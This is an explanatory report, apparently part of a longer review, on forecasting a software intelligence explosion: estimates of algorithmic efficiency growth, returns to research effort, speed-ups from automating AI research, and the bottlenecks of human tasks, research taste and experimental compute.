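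Other evidence suggests a smaller role for data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison of training sets by Li and colleagues (2024). The new dataset from that study reportedly gave a tenfold gain in efficiency, but most older web datasets differed by no more than a factor of three. That difference is far too small to explain most of a gain in the thousands, though newer datasets may have had a larger effect.

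Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) says that data quality may account for most software progress, and that much of the measured gain may come from scaling up a handful of inventions. It adds that earlier studies mostly left out both effects.

Better training data counts as software progress here, but it could help sustain an intelligence explosion only if AI researchers could keep producing it. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text was probably a one-off gain, but that developers could more easily expand the data for later stages of training and partly automate its production. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that data shortages would slow an explosion but not prevent it.

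### Counting everything after pretraining

Estimates for the "whole stack" combine the gains from pretraining with those from later training and from letting a model use tools or think for longer when it answers.

A single change made after pretraining can produce a large gain. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, 2025) estimates that the switch from conventional models to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, was worth as much as ten times more pretraining compute. Reasoning models cost much more to run, however. If pretraining efficiency rose 3x a year for three years and this switch happened once in that time, the combined gain would be 270-fold, or 6.5x a year. The average would then fall unless another change of similar size followed.

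*Forecasting AI time horizon under compute slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency across the whole stack improved about 3.5x a year. The estimate is based on the "time horizons" of AI models, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The method assumes that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the combined growth of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval of 2x to about 37x a year.

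In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined scores from many tests into one capability scale, which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about 6x a year, with very wide uncertainty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports from the same work that software raised capability by 0.30 units a year, while growth in computing power raised it by 0.27. As a rough check, if training compute grew four- to fivefold a year, as other estimates suggest, these figures imply that software progress was worth between 4.7x and 6x a year.

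The highest of these whole-stack figures is 10x a year, from Anson Ho's February 2026 article for Epoch AI. Ho cautions that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was "maybe ~4x/year". He can see data that outsiders can't, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes his guess and considers it misleading as a measure of training efficiency.

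Recent rates are especially hard to estimate because figures for the training compute of new models have been scarce and uncertain since 2024. Most methods treat algorithmic progress as the improvement left over after accounting for computing power, so an error in the compute estimate causes an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Suppose a new model performs as well as last year's methods would have with 12 times the computing power. Algorithms improved 3x if its developer used four times as much computing power, but 6x if it used only twice as much.

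### The lower cost of catching up

Matching an existing model is usually much easier than building a better one. Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of computing power to train the best model of its day, and a year later a rival matches it with 25. Efficiency at that level of performance has risen 40-fold. But the rival may have trained its model on the larger model's answers, a technique called distillation, and it already knew the goal was reachable. Neither advantage would help it build the next leading model with a fortieth of the usual computing power.

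The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, estimates that the algorithmic efficiency of reproducing an existing capability improves 16x to 60x a year. This rate is relevant to how soon many other developers could copy a dangerous system, but it is probably much too high as a measure of how fast the leading company's own methods improve.

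The price of using AI is also an imperfect measure of algorithmic efficiency. Cottier and colleagues (2025), at Epoch AI, found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by 9x to 900x a year, depending on the test and the score. According to *Efficiency vs Capability*, these falls partly reflect cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and spending more on training to get a small model that is cheap to run.

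*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tried to remove some of these effects. It tracked the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download, so that profit margins would distort the results less. It then adjusted for the fall in hardware costs, about 1.3x a year. For a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the remaining gain was 3.2x a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.5x to 6.8x.

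Inference efficiency determines how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips. Its estimated rate of improvement is similar to the rate for pretraining, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this is a coincidence, because distillation explains most of the inference gain. A company with the strongest model can distil it into one that needs less compute to run, but distillation does not by itself produce a stronger model to learn from.

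*Efficiency vs Capability* combines four estimates into a single rate for its model of an intelligence explosion. It gives half the weight to the inference figure of 3.2x and divides the rest equally among the results of Ho and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu, and the part of Gundlach and colleagues' total that doesn't depend on scale. The combined rate is 2.5x a year, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. This rate depends on the choice of sources, because the scale-independent part, at 1.1x, lowers the average and no whole-stack estimate is included.

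Several methods reasonably support an estimate that pretraining efficiency has improved 2x to 3x a year, though this figure includes gains from better data and depends partly on growing budgets. Overall efficiency has probably improved faster, since training after pretraining and longer reasoning add real gains, but the evidence is too weak to choose between 3.5x and 10x a year. Forecasters estimate *r* by dividing the rate of efficiency improvement by the growth rate of research effort, so this uncertainty carries over to *r*.

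| Source | Rate per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7x | Training compute to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2.5x (1.4x to 8x) | Training compute for image classification at a fixed performance |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7x (1.8x to 6.3x) | Pretraining compute for language models, 2012–2023, including better data |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 1.5x | Pretraining, with rough allowances for data and other untested changes |
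| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier | 2.1x, elsewhere cited as 2.5x | Pretraining, extrapolated to the budgets of 2023 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 2.5x | Training time to match GPT-2, 2019–2026 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3.2x (1.5x to 6.8x) | Cost of running open models at a fixed science score, without hardware gains |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5x (2x to 37x) | Whole stack, from the length of tasks that AI can complete |
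| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | About 6x, very uncertain | Whole stack, from a combined capability scale |
| Epoch AI, Anson Ho | 10x | Whole stack |
| MIRI | 16x to 60x | Catching up with an existing capability |

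## How much software progress extra research effort buys

To estimate *r*, a forecaster needs to know how fast both research effort and efficiency have grown. When both growth rates are steady, *r* is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cumulative effort then grows at the same rate as current effort, so the forecaster can use either.

### Research productivity across the economy

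In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared research effort with its results in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. They found that research productivity, the rate of improvement per unit of effort, was falling in field after field.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, also studied the American economy as a whole. They measured results by total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. They measured effort by dividing spending on intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers, which roughly gives the number of researchers. They calculate that between 1948 and 2014 productivity grew 1.41 per cent a year, or about 2.5-fold in total, while effort grew 5.15 per cent a year, or nearly thirtyfold,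 so *r* was about 0.27. Bloom and his co-authors used a different method and got 0.32.

*r* can stay above 1 even as research productivity falls. Suppose a field needs twice as many researchers every two years to keep efficiency doubling every year. Its research productivity halves every two years, but *r* is 2 because efficiency doubles twice each time the number of researchers doubles. In semiconductors, for example, research productivity has fallen, but Forethought reports an estimate that each doubling of cumulative research spending has historically halved the cost of computing power about seven times. For graphics processors, the chips used for most AI, the figure was about five between 2006 and 2022. Both figures may be somewhat too high.

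The evidence for the American economy is also weaker than it looks. When Erdil and colleagues fitted a version of Jones's law with random shocks to the same data, they got a similar return of about 0.25, but they could not rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). Effort and productivity had risen so closely together that 67 years of data held only about as much information as three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. Research is very unlikely to have no effect on productivity, so the problem may be how the economists measured effort.

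### Estimates for five kinds of software

The best software data that Erdil and colleagues found come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. They converted its gains in Elo rating into gains in efficiency, counting about 99 points as a doubling. They measured research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Efficiency grew 55 per cent a year and testing 23 per cent, a ratio of 2.4.

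This simple ratio was about three times too high. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength to fit a version of Jones's law that allows for sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a small neural network. They estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above or below 1. Dividing the growth rates works well when both are steady, or when effort keeps rising and λ is large, but Stockfish's λ was only about 0.39.

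For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers on each subject. They then used a Bayesian method, which starts from a broad range of possible values for *r*, in this case about 0.03 to 37, and narrows it using the data.

| Software | Growth in efficiency | Simple ratio | Estimate of *r* (90 per cent interval) |
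|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 2013–2024 | 55 per cent a year | 2.4 | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Doubled every 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Doubled every 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
| Logic solvers, 1997–2018 | Doubled every 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Doubled every 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |

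In reinforcement learning, a system is more efficient if it needs less practice to reach a given score. The logic solvers are programs that search for a way to make a complicated logical formula true.

A field can progress slowly and still have a high return on research effort. The logic solvers improved much more slowly than computer vision but have a higher *r* because their field grew so little. The simple ratios imply that the number of authors doubled about every eight years for logic solvers and every 13 months for computer vision.

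The estimate for logic solvers is also the only one whose whole interval lies above 1, and it is based on very little data. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and a paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. They warn that all four Bayesian estimates depend on the starting assumptions, and that there is too little data to check whether Jones's law fits these fields.

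### Forethought's adjustments for AI

In their estimate for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give the most weight to computer vision, where *r* is about 1.4. Preliminary work at Epoch AI suggested a value at least as high for language models. Eth and Davidson also made a rough calculation for algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm improved 28 per cent a year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew about 7 per cent a year, which gives an *r* of about 4. They advise treating this figure with great caution.

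Eth and Davidson then adjust for gains that these estimates leave out. Improvements in training algorithms multiply with improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and scaffolding, and with methods that let a model think faster. They judge that including these gains could raise *r* by up to a factor of two.

Estimates of *r* can also be adjusted for gains in capability, which studies of efficiency can miss. Forethought counts such a gain as a doubling of software if it raises the AI's total research output as much as a doubling of efficiency would. Suppose research effort doubles, efficiency doubles, and new abilities also make each AI researcher as useful as two earlier ones. Software has then doubled twice, and *r* is 2 instead of 1. Eth and Davidson think capability gains could plausibly raise *r* by another factor of two.

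With these adjustments, their best guess for *r* is roughly 1 to 4. The range is a judgement, since applying both adjustments in full to 1.4 would give 5.6. Neither factor of two was measured, and the adjustments may overlap. For example, fine-tuning counts as an improvement made after training, but it is also one of Forethought's main examples of a capability gain.

The last adjustment halves the range to about 0.5 to 2, because a software intelligence explosion would have to run on a fixed stock of chips. In the past, researchers had ever more computing power for experiments. Each new scale of training also gave them new easy ideas to find, which would stop happening if the scale stopped growing. Eth and Davidson would choose a value near the bottom of the range if progress requires large experiments, and near the top if methods that need less compute, such as prompting and scaffolding,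 can yield large gains.

The middle of this range on a logarithmic scale is exactly 1, the threshold between acceleration and slowdown. In the earlier example, where λ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take 5.2 months at the top of the range (*r* = 2) and more than six years at the bottom (*r* = 0.5). Davidson and Houlden later used a wider range, from 0.4 to 3.6.

### A calculation from staff and chips

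Measuring research effort by counting published papers or their authors makes less sense for today's leading AI companies, which keep much of their research secret and spend heavily on computing power. Cunningham and colleagues instead combine several inputs, mainly staff and chips, and weight the growth of each by its share of research spending. This assumes that a company tries to get the most research for its money. If another million dollars of chips advanced research more than another million dollars of salaries, the company would shift money to chips until the two were equally useful. At that point, an input that takes two thirds of the budget has an elasticity of two thirds, meaning that one per cent more of it adds about 0.67 per cent to research effort.

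Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the number of staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3x a year. They also cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. With staff growing 2.5x a year and the remaining two thirds of the weight on chips, the logarithmic growth rate of effort is

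⅓ × ln(2.5) + ⅔ × ln(3.3) = 0.31 + 0.80 ≈ 1.10

This means that research effort triples each year. If efficiency also triples each year, its growth rate is ln(3), or about 1.10, and *r* is about 1.0. The faster estimates of efficiency growth give much higher returns:

| Growth in efficiency per year | Implied *r* |
|---|---|
| 2.1x | 0.7 |
| 2.7x | 0.9 |
| 3x | 1.0 |
| 3.5x | 1.1 |
| 6x | 1.6 |
| 10x | 2.1 |

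The weights are only illustrative, because nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their research budgets. They hardly affect the result, since staff and chips have grown at similar rates. With efficiency growing 3x a year, *r* would be 1.2 if staff had all the weight and 0.9 if chips did. The rate of efficiency growth matters far more, and it is the least certain number in the calculation.

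In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) collected similar figures for OpenAI alone. Between 2022 and 2025, its computing power grew about 3.7x a year and its staff about 2.3x. They estimated from the company's 2024 budget that computing power made up 59 to 75 per cent of research spending. With their central estimate of 67 per cent and efficiency growing 3x a year, *r* is again just below 1.

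These calculations leave out a third input, the computing power companies use to run AI models that help with research. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend on it. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That means the share was at most one per cent at the start, so leaving out this input probably made little difference in earlier years. For 2026, leaving it out could understate growth in research effort and overstate *r*.

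### Problems with the measurements

Even without this omission, the record is short, since OpenAI's figures cover only three years. Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that efficiency grew at a constant rate, although reasoning models may have made it grow faster. If progress was speeding up or slowing down, dividing two averages can give an answer that is wrong by as much as a factor of three, as the Stockfish data show.

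Counting staff is also a crude way to measure research effort. AI companies employ salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers, and a new researcher may be less productive than the first few a company hired. Companies also benefit from research they don't pay for. The transformer, for example, uses "residual connections", which owed much to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the growth rate of effort and raise *r*. If total effort had only doubled each year while efficiency tripled, *r* would be 1.6 instead of 1.0.

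Fast progress can also attract research effort as well as result from it, because researchers and money tend to flow into fields that already look promising. Economists often deal with this by finding a factor that changes research effort but doesn't affect progress in any other way. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a factor for Stockfish and found nothing suitable.

The data constrain λ even less. This exponent determines how sharply progress speeds up or slows down for a given *r*. For the four kinds of software with a single rate of progress, the central estimates of λ range from about 1.3 to 2.1. Taken literally, these values mean that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. They hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either exponent alone.

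Even a good estimate of *r* for the past might mislead about an intelligence explosion. Economists designed Jones's law for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. An explosion could increase the AI workforce by orders of magnitude in a few years. The law sets no hard limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so under the law a sudden, enormous increase in their number produces almost instant progress. Ho and Whitfill object that even unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers could not make unlimited progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

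### Progress with more labour but no more chips

The measured *r* gives the combined return to staff and computing power, because both grew during the years in the data. If chips stopped growing, AI could still supply more labour, but labour is only one of the inputs. Ho and Whitfill illustrate this with a standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas function. With the weights used above, it becomes

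research effort = staff^⅓ × computing power^⅔

Doubling both staff and computing power doubles research effort, but doubling staff alone raises it by 26 per cent (a factor of 2^⅓). Adding staff alone therefore gives a third of the measured return. An *r* of 1.0 falls to 0.33, and even the 2.1 implied by efficiency growth of 10x a year falls to 0.7. For the corrected *r* to stay above 1, the measured *r* would have to exceed 3, which would require efficiency to grow about 27x a year. The correction puts all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates below 1, including those for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that they based on counts of published papers.

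Estimates that count only researchers also wrongly credit them with progress that came from extra computing power. In the example where efficiency grows 3x a year, dividing by staff growth alone gives an *r* of 1.2. If the formula is right, the return to labour with chips held fixed is 0.33, so the estimate is almost four times too high.

The correction is larger than Forethought's, which only halves *r*, and it depends on how easily labour can replace computing power. The formula assumes a middle case in which extra researchers always help, but by less and less if computing power doesn't grow too. Past data can't show whether this is right, because staff and computing power grew together. If both roughly triple every year, the record would look much the same whether researchers or computing power caused most of the progress.

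### The case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill conclude that theory and statistics have yielded most of what they can from the existing data. They argue that experiments are now the best way to make progress, because an experimenter can change one input while holding the others fixed.

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how many useful improvements they find. If researchers with little computing power did nearly as well as those with a lot, a fixed stock of chips would be less of an obstacle than the Cobb–Douglas formula implies. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could make progress with many small experiments.

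A third proposal is to measure how much software progress comes from better data, by varying the algorithm and the training data separately. Patel and Han ran a small-scale experiment of this kind and found that data accounted for most of the improvement in pretraining. Ho and Whitfill say such a result could make a software intelligence explosion less likely, though they add that AI might also learn to produce better data.

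Experiments also have limits. Testing whether a method works at the largest scale requires a training run of that size, which only a few companies can afford. Extrapolating from the results to a future with millions of AI researchers would still require a model, and that model could be wrong.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could run the most direct test by giving teams random amounts of both labour and computing power. This would be expensive, though less so if a company varied AI labour instead of human labour. Asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both would be cheaper still. The answers would be opinions, but they would address the effect of labour alone, which can't be isolated using the growth records of the past few years. Companies could also improve the existing estimates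 without any experiment by publishing how much computing power they use to train new models and how many of their staff do research.

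## How much faster research would go once AI does it

A company that fully automated its research would gain a vast amount of research labour but no more chips. The initial speed-up is how many times faster its software progress would become at that point, before any further feedback. It depends on how many AI researchers the chips can run, how fast those researchers think and how good they are.

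Davidson and Houlden assume that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 copies that are equally capable and think 30 times as fast, which increases research labour 900-fold. In one illustration, they describe 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top human experts, which corresponds to a company that had about 1,000 human researchers. Each AI researcher would do a year's worth of human thinking in 12 days.

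Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, start from the hardware instead. They imagine a future company with ten million H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, that sets aside a fifth of them for running AI researchers. They suppose that ten chips can run one researcher as good as the best people, at 50 times human speed. The number of AI researchers is then

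*N* = 2,000,000 ÷ 10 = 200,000

Working around the clock accounts for a factor of three in the speed. The figure of ten chips per researcher is a guess about future software, and Greenblatt and Lifland accept that the first such systems might be fewer and slower if they have to reason at length.

The quality of these researchers may matter as much as their number. In *When AI starts writing itself*, an article by the news site Transformer, Davidson estimates that fewer than a hundred top researchers may be driving today's biggest AI innovations. If he is right, thousands of copies of one of them would be worth far more than thousands of copies of an average employee.

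### The penalty for working in parallel

Multiplying the labour by 900 would make research less than 900 times faster. If the parallel-research exponent, λ, is 0.5, a workforce 100 times as large makes research ten times faster, before accounting for any other bottleneck. The speed-up is fourfold if λ is 0.3 and 25-fold if λ is 0.7.

Faster thinking avoids this penalty, because a researcher who thinks 30 times as fast has nobody extra to coordinate with. Davidson and Houlden therefore treat speed and numbers separately. They set λ at 0.6 and apply it only to the number of copies. They then raise both gains to the power 0.5, because research also needs computing power for experiments:

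initial speed-up = 30^(0.6 × 0.5) × 30^0.5 = 2.8 × 5.5 ≈ 15

By the same formula, research would go less than 8 times as fast if the whole 900-fold increase came from extra copies at human speed, and 30 times as fast if it all came from faster thinking.

Ho and Whitfill's objection that Jones's law sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once applies here too. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) adds such a limit to the model and lets it rise as the tools for dividing up and coordinating research improve. Greenblatt and Lifland allow for something similar by lowering the exponent as the company grows. They use 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 employees and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000.

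AI researchers might be easier to coordinate than people. Trammell points out that new copies can start with everything an existing copy knows, and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. He thinks switching from human to AI researchers could therefore bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But today's copies share the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

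The limit also affects whether progress keeps accelerating after the initial speed-up. In Trammell's model, the usual condition on *r* still holds if better technology raises the limit at least as fast as the research workforce grows. If the limit rises more slowly, an explosion takes longer, or growth settles at a higher but steady rate. He says researchers have barely studied how fast the limit rises. As one test, he proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and comparing their progress over a fixed period.

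### What AI researchers expect

Few people have asked AI researchers how large the speed-up would be. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had 30 copies of each person there, each as capable as the original and 30 times as fast. In this scenario, computing power for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have enough extra chips to run the copies. Each researcher estimated how long a given amount of progress would take.

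| Researcher | Progress at the normal pace, and time needed with the copies | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 to 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5x; 2x to 2.5x; 3x |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3x |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20x |
| 4 | 3 years in about 4 months; 10 years in 3 to 4 | 10x; 2.5x to 3.3x |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 to 2 | 3x; 5x to 10x |

Forethought summarises the researchers' answers as a speed-up of between 2 and 20 times. The researchers disagreed even more about where the speed-up would come from. One thought better allocation of staff and chips would speed a project up by 5 per cent, while another thought it could do so by a factor of 10 to 100. Most said the main obstacle was the time needed to run experiments.

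The interviewers found the five interviewees through their professional networks, and Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The scenario also includes free chips for running the copies, which makes it more favourable than one in which AI researchers and experiments compete for the same hardware.

Davidson and Houlden turn these answers into estimates for software alone. The average answer (a geometric mean) was a fivefold speed-up in overall AI progress. They assume that software has recently produced half of AI progress, so they double the figure to get a tenfold speed-up in software progress. (If the other half continued at its usual pace, the exact figure would be 9.) They compare this with results from other methods, including two from Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), which is part of the research behind the scenario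 AI 2027.

| Method | Speed-up in software progress |
|---|---|
| Interviews with five researchers, asked for the total | 10x |
| The same interviews, asked about each source of gains separately | 28x |
| AI 2027 interviews about working with a tenth of the computing power | 21x |
| AI 2027 analysis of particular gains | 5x for AI that excels only at coding, 417x for AI that excels at all AI research |
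| Formula with λ at 0.6 | 15x |

Davidson and Houlden estimate that research would speed up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They chose a low median partly because weaker AI systems may find the easiest improvements before full automation. The range is a judgement. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because the figures of 10 and 28 come from the same five people.

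An eightfold speed-up would make the earlier example of a one-month first doubling realistic. Pretraining efficiency currently doubles every 8.4 months at the measured rate, and with the speed-up it would double in about one month. Davidson and Houlden also count capability gains and put the recent doubling time of software at three months, which the same speed-up would cut to 11 days.

Greenblatt and Lifland estimate the speed-up by asking how much progress a company would lose if its staff were slower. Their imaginary NormalCorp has 4,000 employees and a year to work. SlowCorp has the same total computing power but only 800 employees, none better than NormalCorp's median researcher, and only a week to work. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of its year. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 researchers as good as the best people, with the equivalent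 of 50 years to work. If such a large cut in labour would slow research at least tenfold, he argues, an even larger increase should speed it up by at least as much. His best guess is a speed-up of about 20 times. Davidson and Houlden's formula gives 23 times for the same increase in numbers and speed, without counting the improvement in quality.

The comparison could fail if companies already have about the right balance of staff and chips. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would grow much less wheat, but a hundred times the water would hardly help. Greenblatt replies that AI research has progressed with widely varying amounts of computing power, which has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet in 2012. This is reason to doubt that today's balance is special, but it concerns increases in computing power rather than labour, so the estimate still depends on a guess about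 a hypothetical company.

In METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters gave fairly low odds to a sharp acceleration. Participants estimated the chance that, before 2029, some two-year period would bring as much growth in "effective compute" as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines growth in computing power with gains in algorithmic efficiency. The median answer was 20 per cent among eight people with experience of forecasting AI, and 8 per cent among ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding general forecasting records.

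These odds reflect both whether AI will automate research in time and how much that would speed up progress. When respondents assumed that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5 and 18 per cent. The experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. If software and computing power contribute equally to progress and only software speeds up, software progress has to become five times as fast for the total to triple.

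### When people still do part of the work

If a tenth of the work stays at human pace, the whole can go at most ten times faster, however quickly AI does the rest. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law. When people do a share *h* of the work and AI does the remainder *s* times as fast,

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *s*)

With AI working 100 times as fast as people, the speed-up depends mostly on how much work is left to them:

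| Share of the work left to people | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2x |
| 10 per cent | 9x |
| 1 per cent | 50x |
| None | 100x |

Kokotajlo and Lifland apply similar reasoning to an AI that is superhuman at coding but not at the rest of research. They estimate that it would make coding about 100 times faster but software progress only about five times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. The formula gives the same speed-up if a fifth of the work stays at its old pace. For an AI as good as the best human researchers at everything in AI research, and much faster, they estimate a 25-fold speed-up. They say all these figures rely heavily on intuition. In a later forecast, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), they expected smaller gains before full automation. This was a major reason they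 pushed their date for fully automated coding about three to five years later.

Charles Jones, whose 1995 model of innovation underlies most of this work, makes a broader version of the argument in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He writes that each of us has 100 million times more transistors on our desks than people had in the 1970s, yet we are not 100 million times more productive. Computers can do the calculations, but people still have to decide which ones to do. Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". He thinks economic growth will speed up substantially only once the vast majority of them are gone (quoted in Kling 2026, *AI Links, 8/21/2026*).

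Jones and Tonetti model this with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for a shortage of another. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) gives Jones's value as 0.2, which means that extra output on one task is a poor replacement for another. With that value, and with *x* as the output of each task compared with today, the standard formula for equally important tasks is

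total output = (average of *x*^(−4) over all tasks)^(−1/4)

Suppose AI makes output unlimited on nine tasks out of ten. If output on the tenth stays the same, the total rises by only 78 per cent, since 0.1^(−1/4) is 1.78. If the people who did the other nine tasks move to the tenth and raise its output tenfold, the total can rise almost 18-fold. An AI company is probably closer to the second case, because researchers who no longer write code can spend their time choosing experiments and interpreting results.

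Bayesian Investor replies to Jones that the limit disappears once AI can do the last task too, because the elasticity stops mattering when no weak links remain. Jones expects that to take a long time, because automation has taken over only about 2 per cent of tasks a year over the past century. If that is 2 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, halving them takes about 34 years. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) identifies such bottlenecks as the main reason economists expect much slower growth than AI researchers do. Much of the dispute is about whether a general-purpose AI would leave the same long tail of difficult tasks as earlier machines did.

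For AI research, the weak-links argument is strongest before full automation, because full automation by definition leaves no research task that only people can do. The argument can explain why AI that writes nearly all of a company's code might make progress only a few times faster. It does not show that progress would stay slow once AI took over the remaining research tasks, although experiments would still take time. A company could also keep a weak link on purpose, for example by having people check each new system for safety. Davidson and Houlden's scenario excludes such pauses.

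### Why research taste may come last

Many researchers expect the last bottleneck to be "research taste", which the AI Futures Project uses to mean skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from their results. A lab can test only a fraction of its ideas, so a researcher who picks better experiments makes more progress with the same chips. Even people known for good taste often choose experiments that fail.

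Coding is easier to automate than research decisions because its results are easier to check. Tests can be run on a program within seconds, and the results can be used as a training signal. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that a research decision is much harder to score, since its value may become clear only after months of work, and nobody knows what the rejected experiments would have found. They suggest training AI to predict the results of experiments before they are run, or withholding the past six months of data from a model and asking it to identify the most promising breakthroughs of that period. They also give a 15 per cent chance that the first AI with superhuman coding skills would already match or nearly match the best human researchers.

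Researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) made the same distinction, and thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Fifteen separated having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two said the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, because AI can already produce ideas in large numbers. A doctoral student added that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical. The sample was not random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

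It is also unclear how much better than people an AI could become at choosing experiments. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that competent researchers already choose almost as well as anyone could, because experimental results are noisy and past experiments offer limited guidance. Another thought that a few experiments probably produce most of the value, in which case an AI that found more of them could speed up progress a great deal. AI Futures Project is more optimistic, and in its fastest scenarios, improvements in research taste make each doubling of AI capability quicker than the last, without more chips or better coding.

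## Whether computing power and training time would hold software back

Even an AI with excellent research taste would need chips to test its ideas. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and a million chips for experiments, or 1,000 chips per researcher. If it switches to a million AI researchers without buying more chips, each gets one. The real figure would be lower, because running the AI researchers takes chips too. Research labour could therefore grow a thousandfold while the company ran no more experiments than before, which is the strongest objection to a software intelligence explosion.

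AI companies already spend far more on experiments than on training the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs for released models. The rest paid for test runs at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and other work. The split is approximate because Epoch AI combined press reports of OpenAI's total spending with its own estimates of what each released model cost to train. Epoch AI reports that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, also spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

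With the other $4.5 billion, OpenAI could have repeated that year's final runs only nine times. A million researchers could not each test an idea at full scale on such a budget. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expects that experiments will still need more resources than researchers after automation, with 35 per cent of the leading company's computing power going to experiments and 5 to 10 per cent to running the AI researchers.

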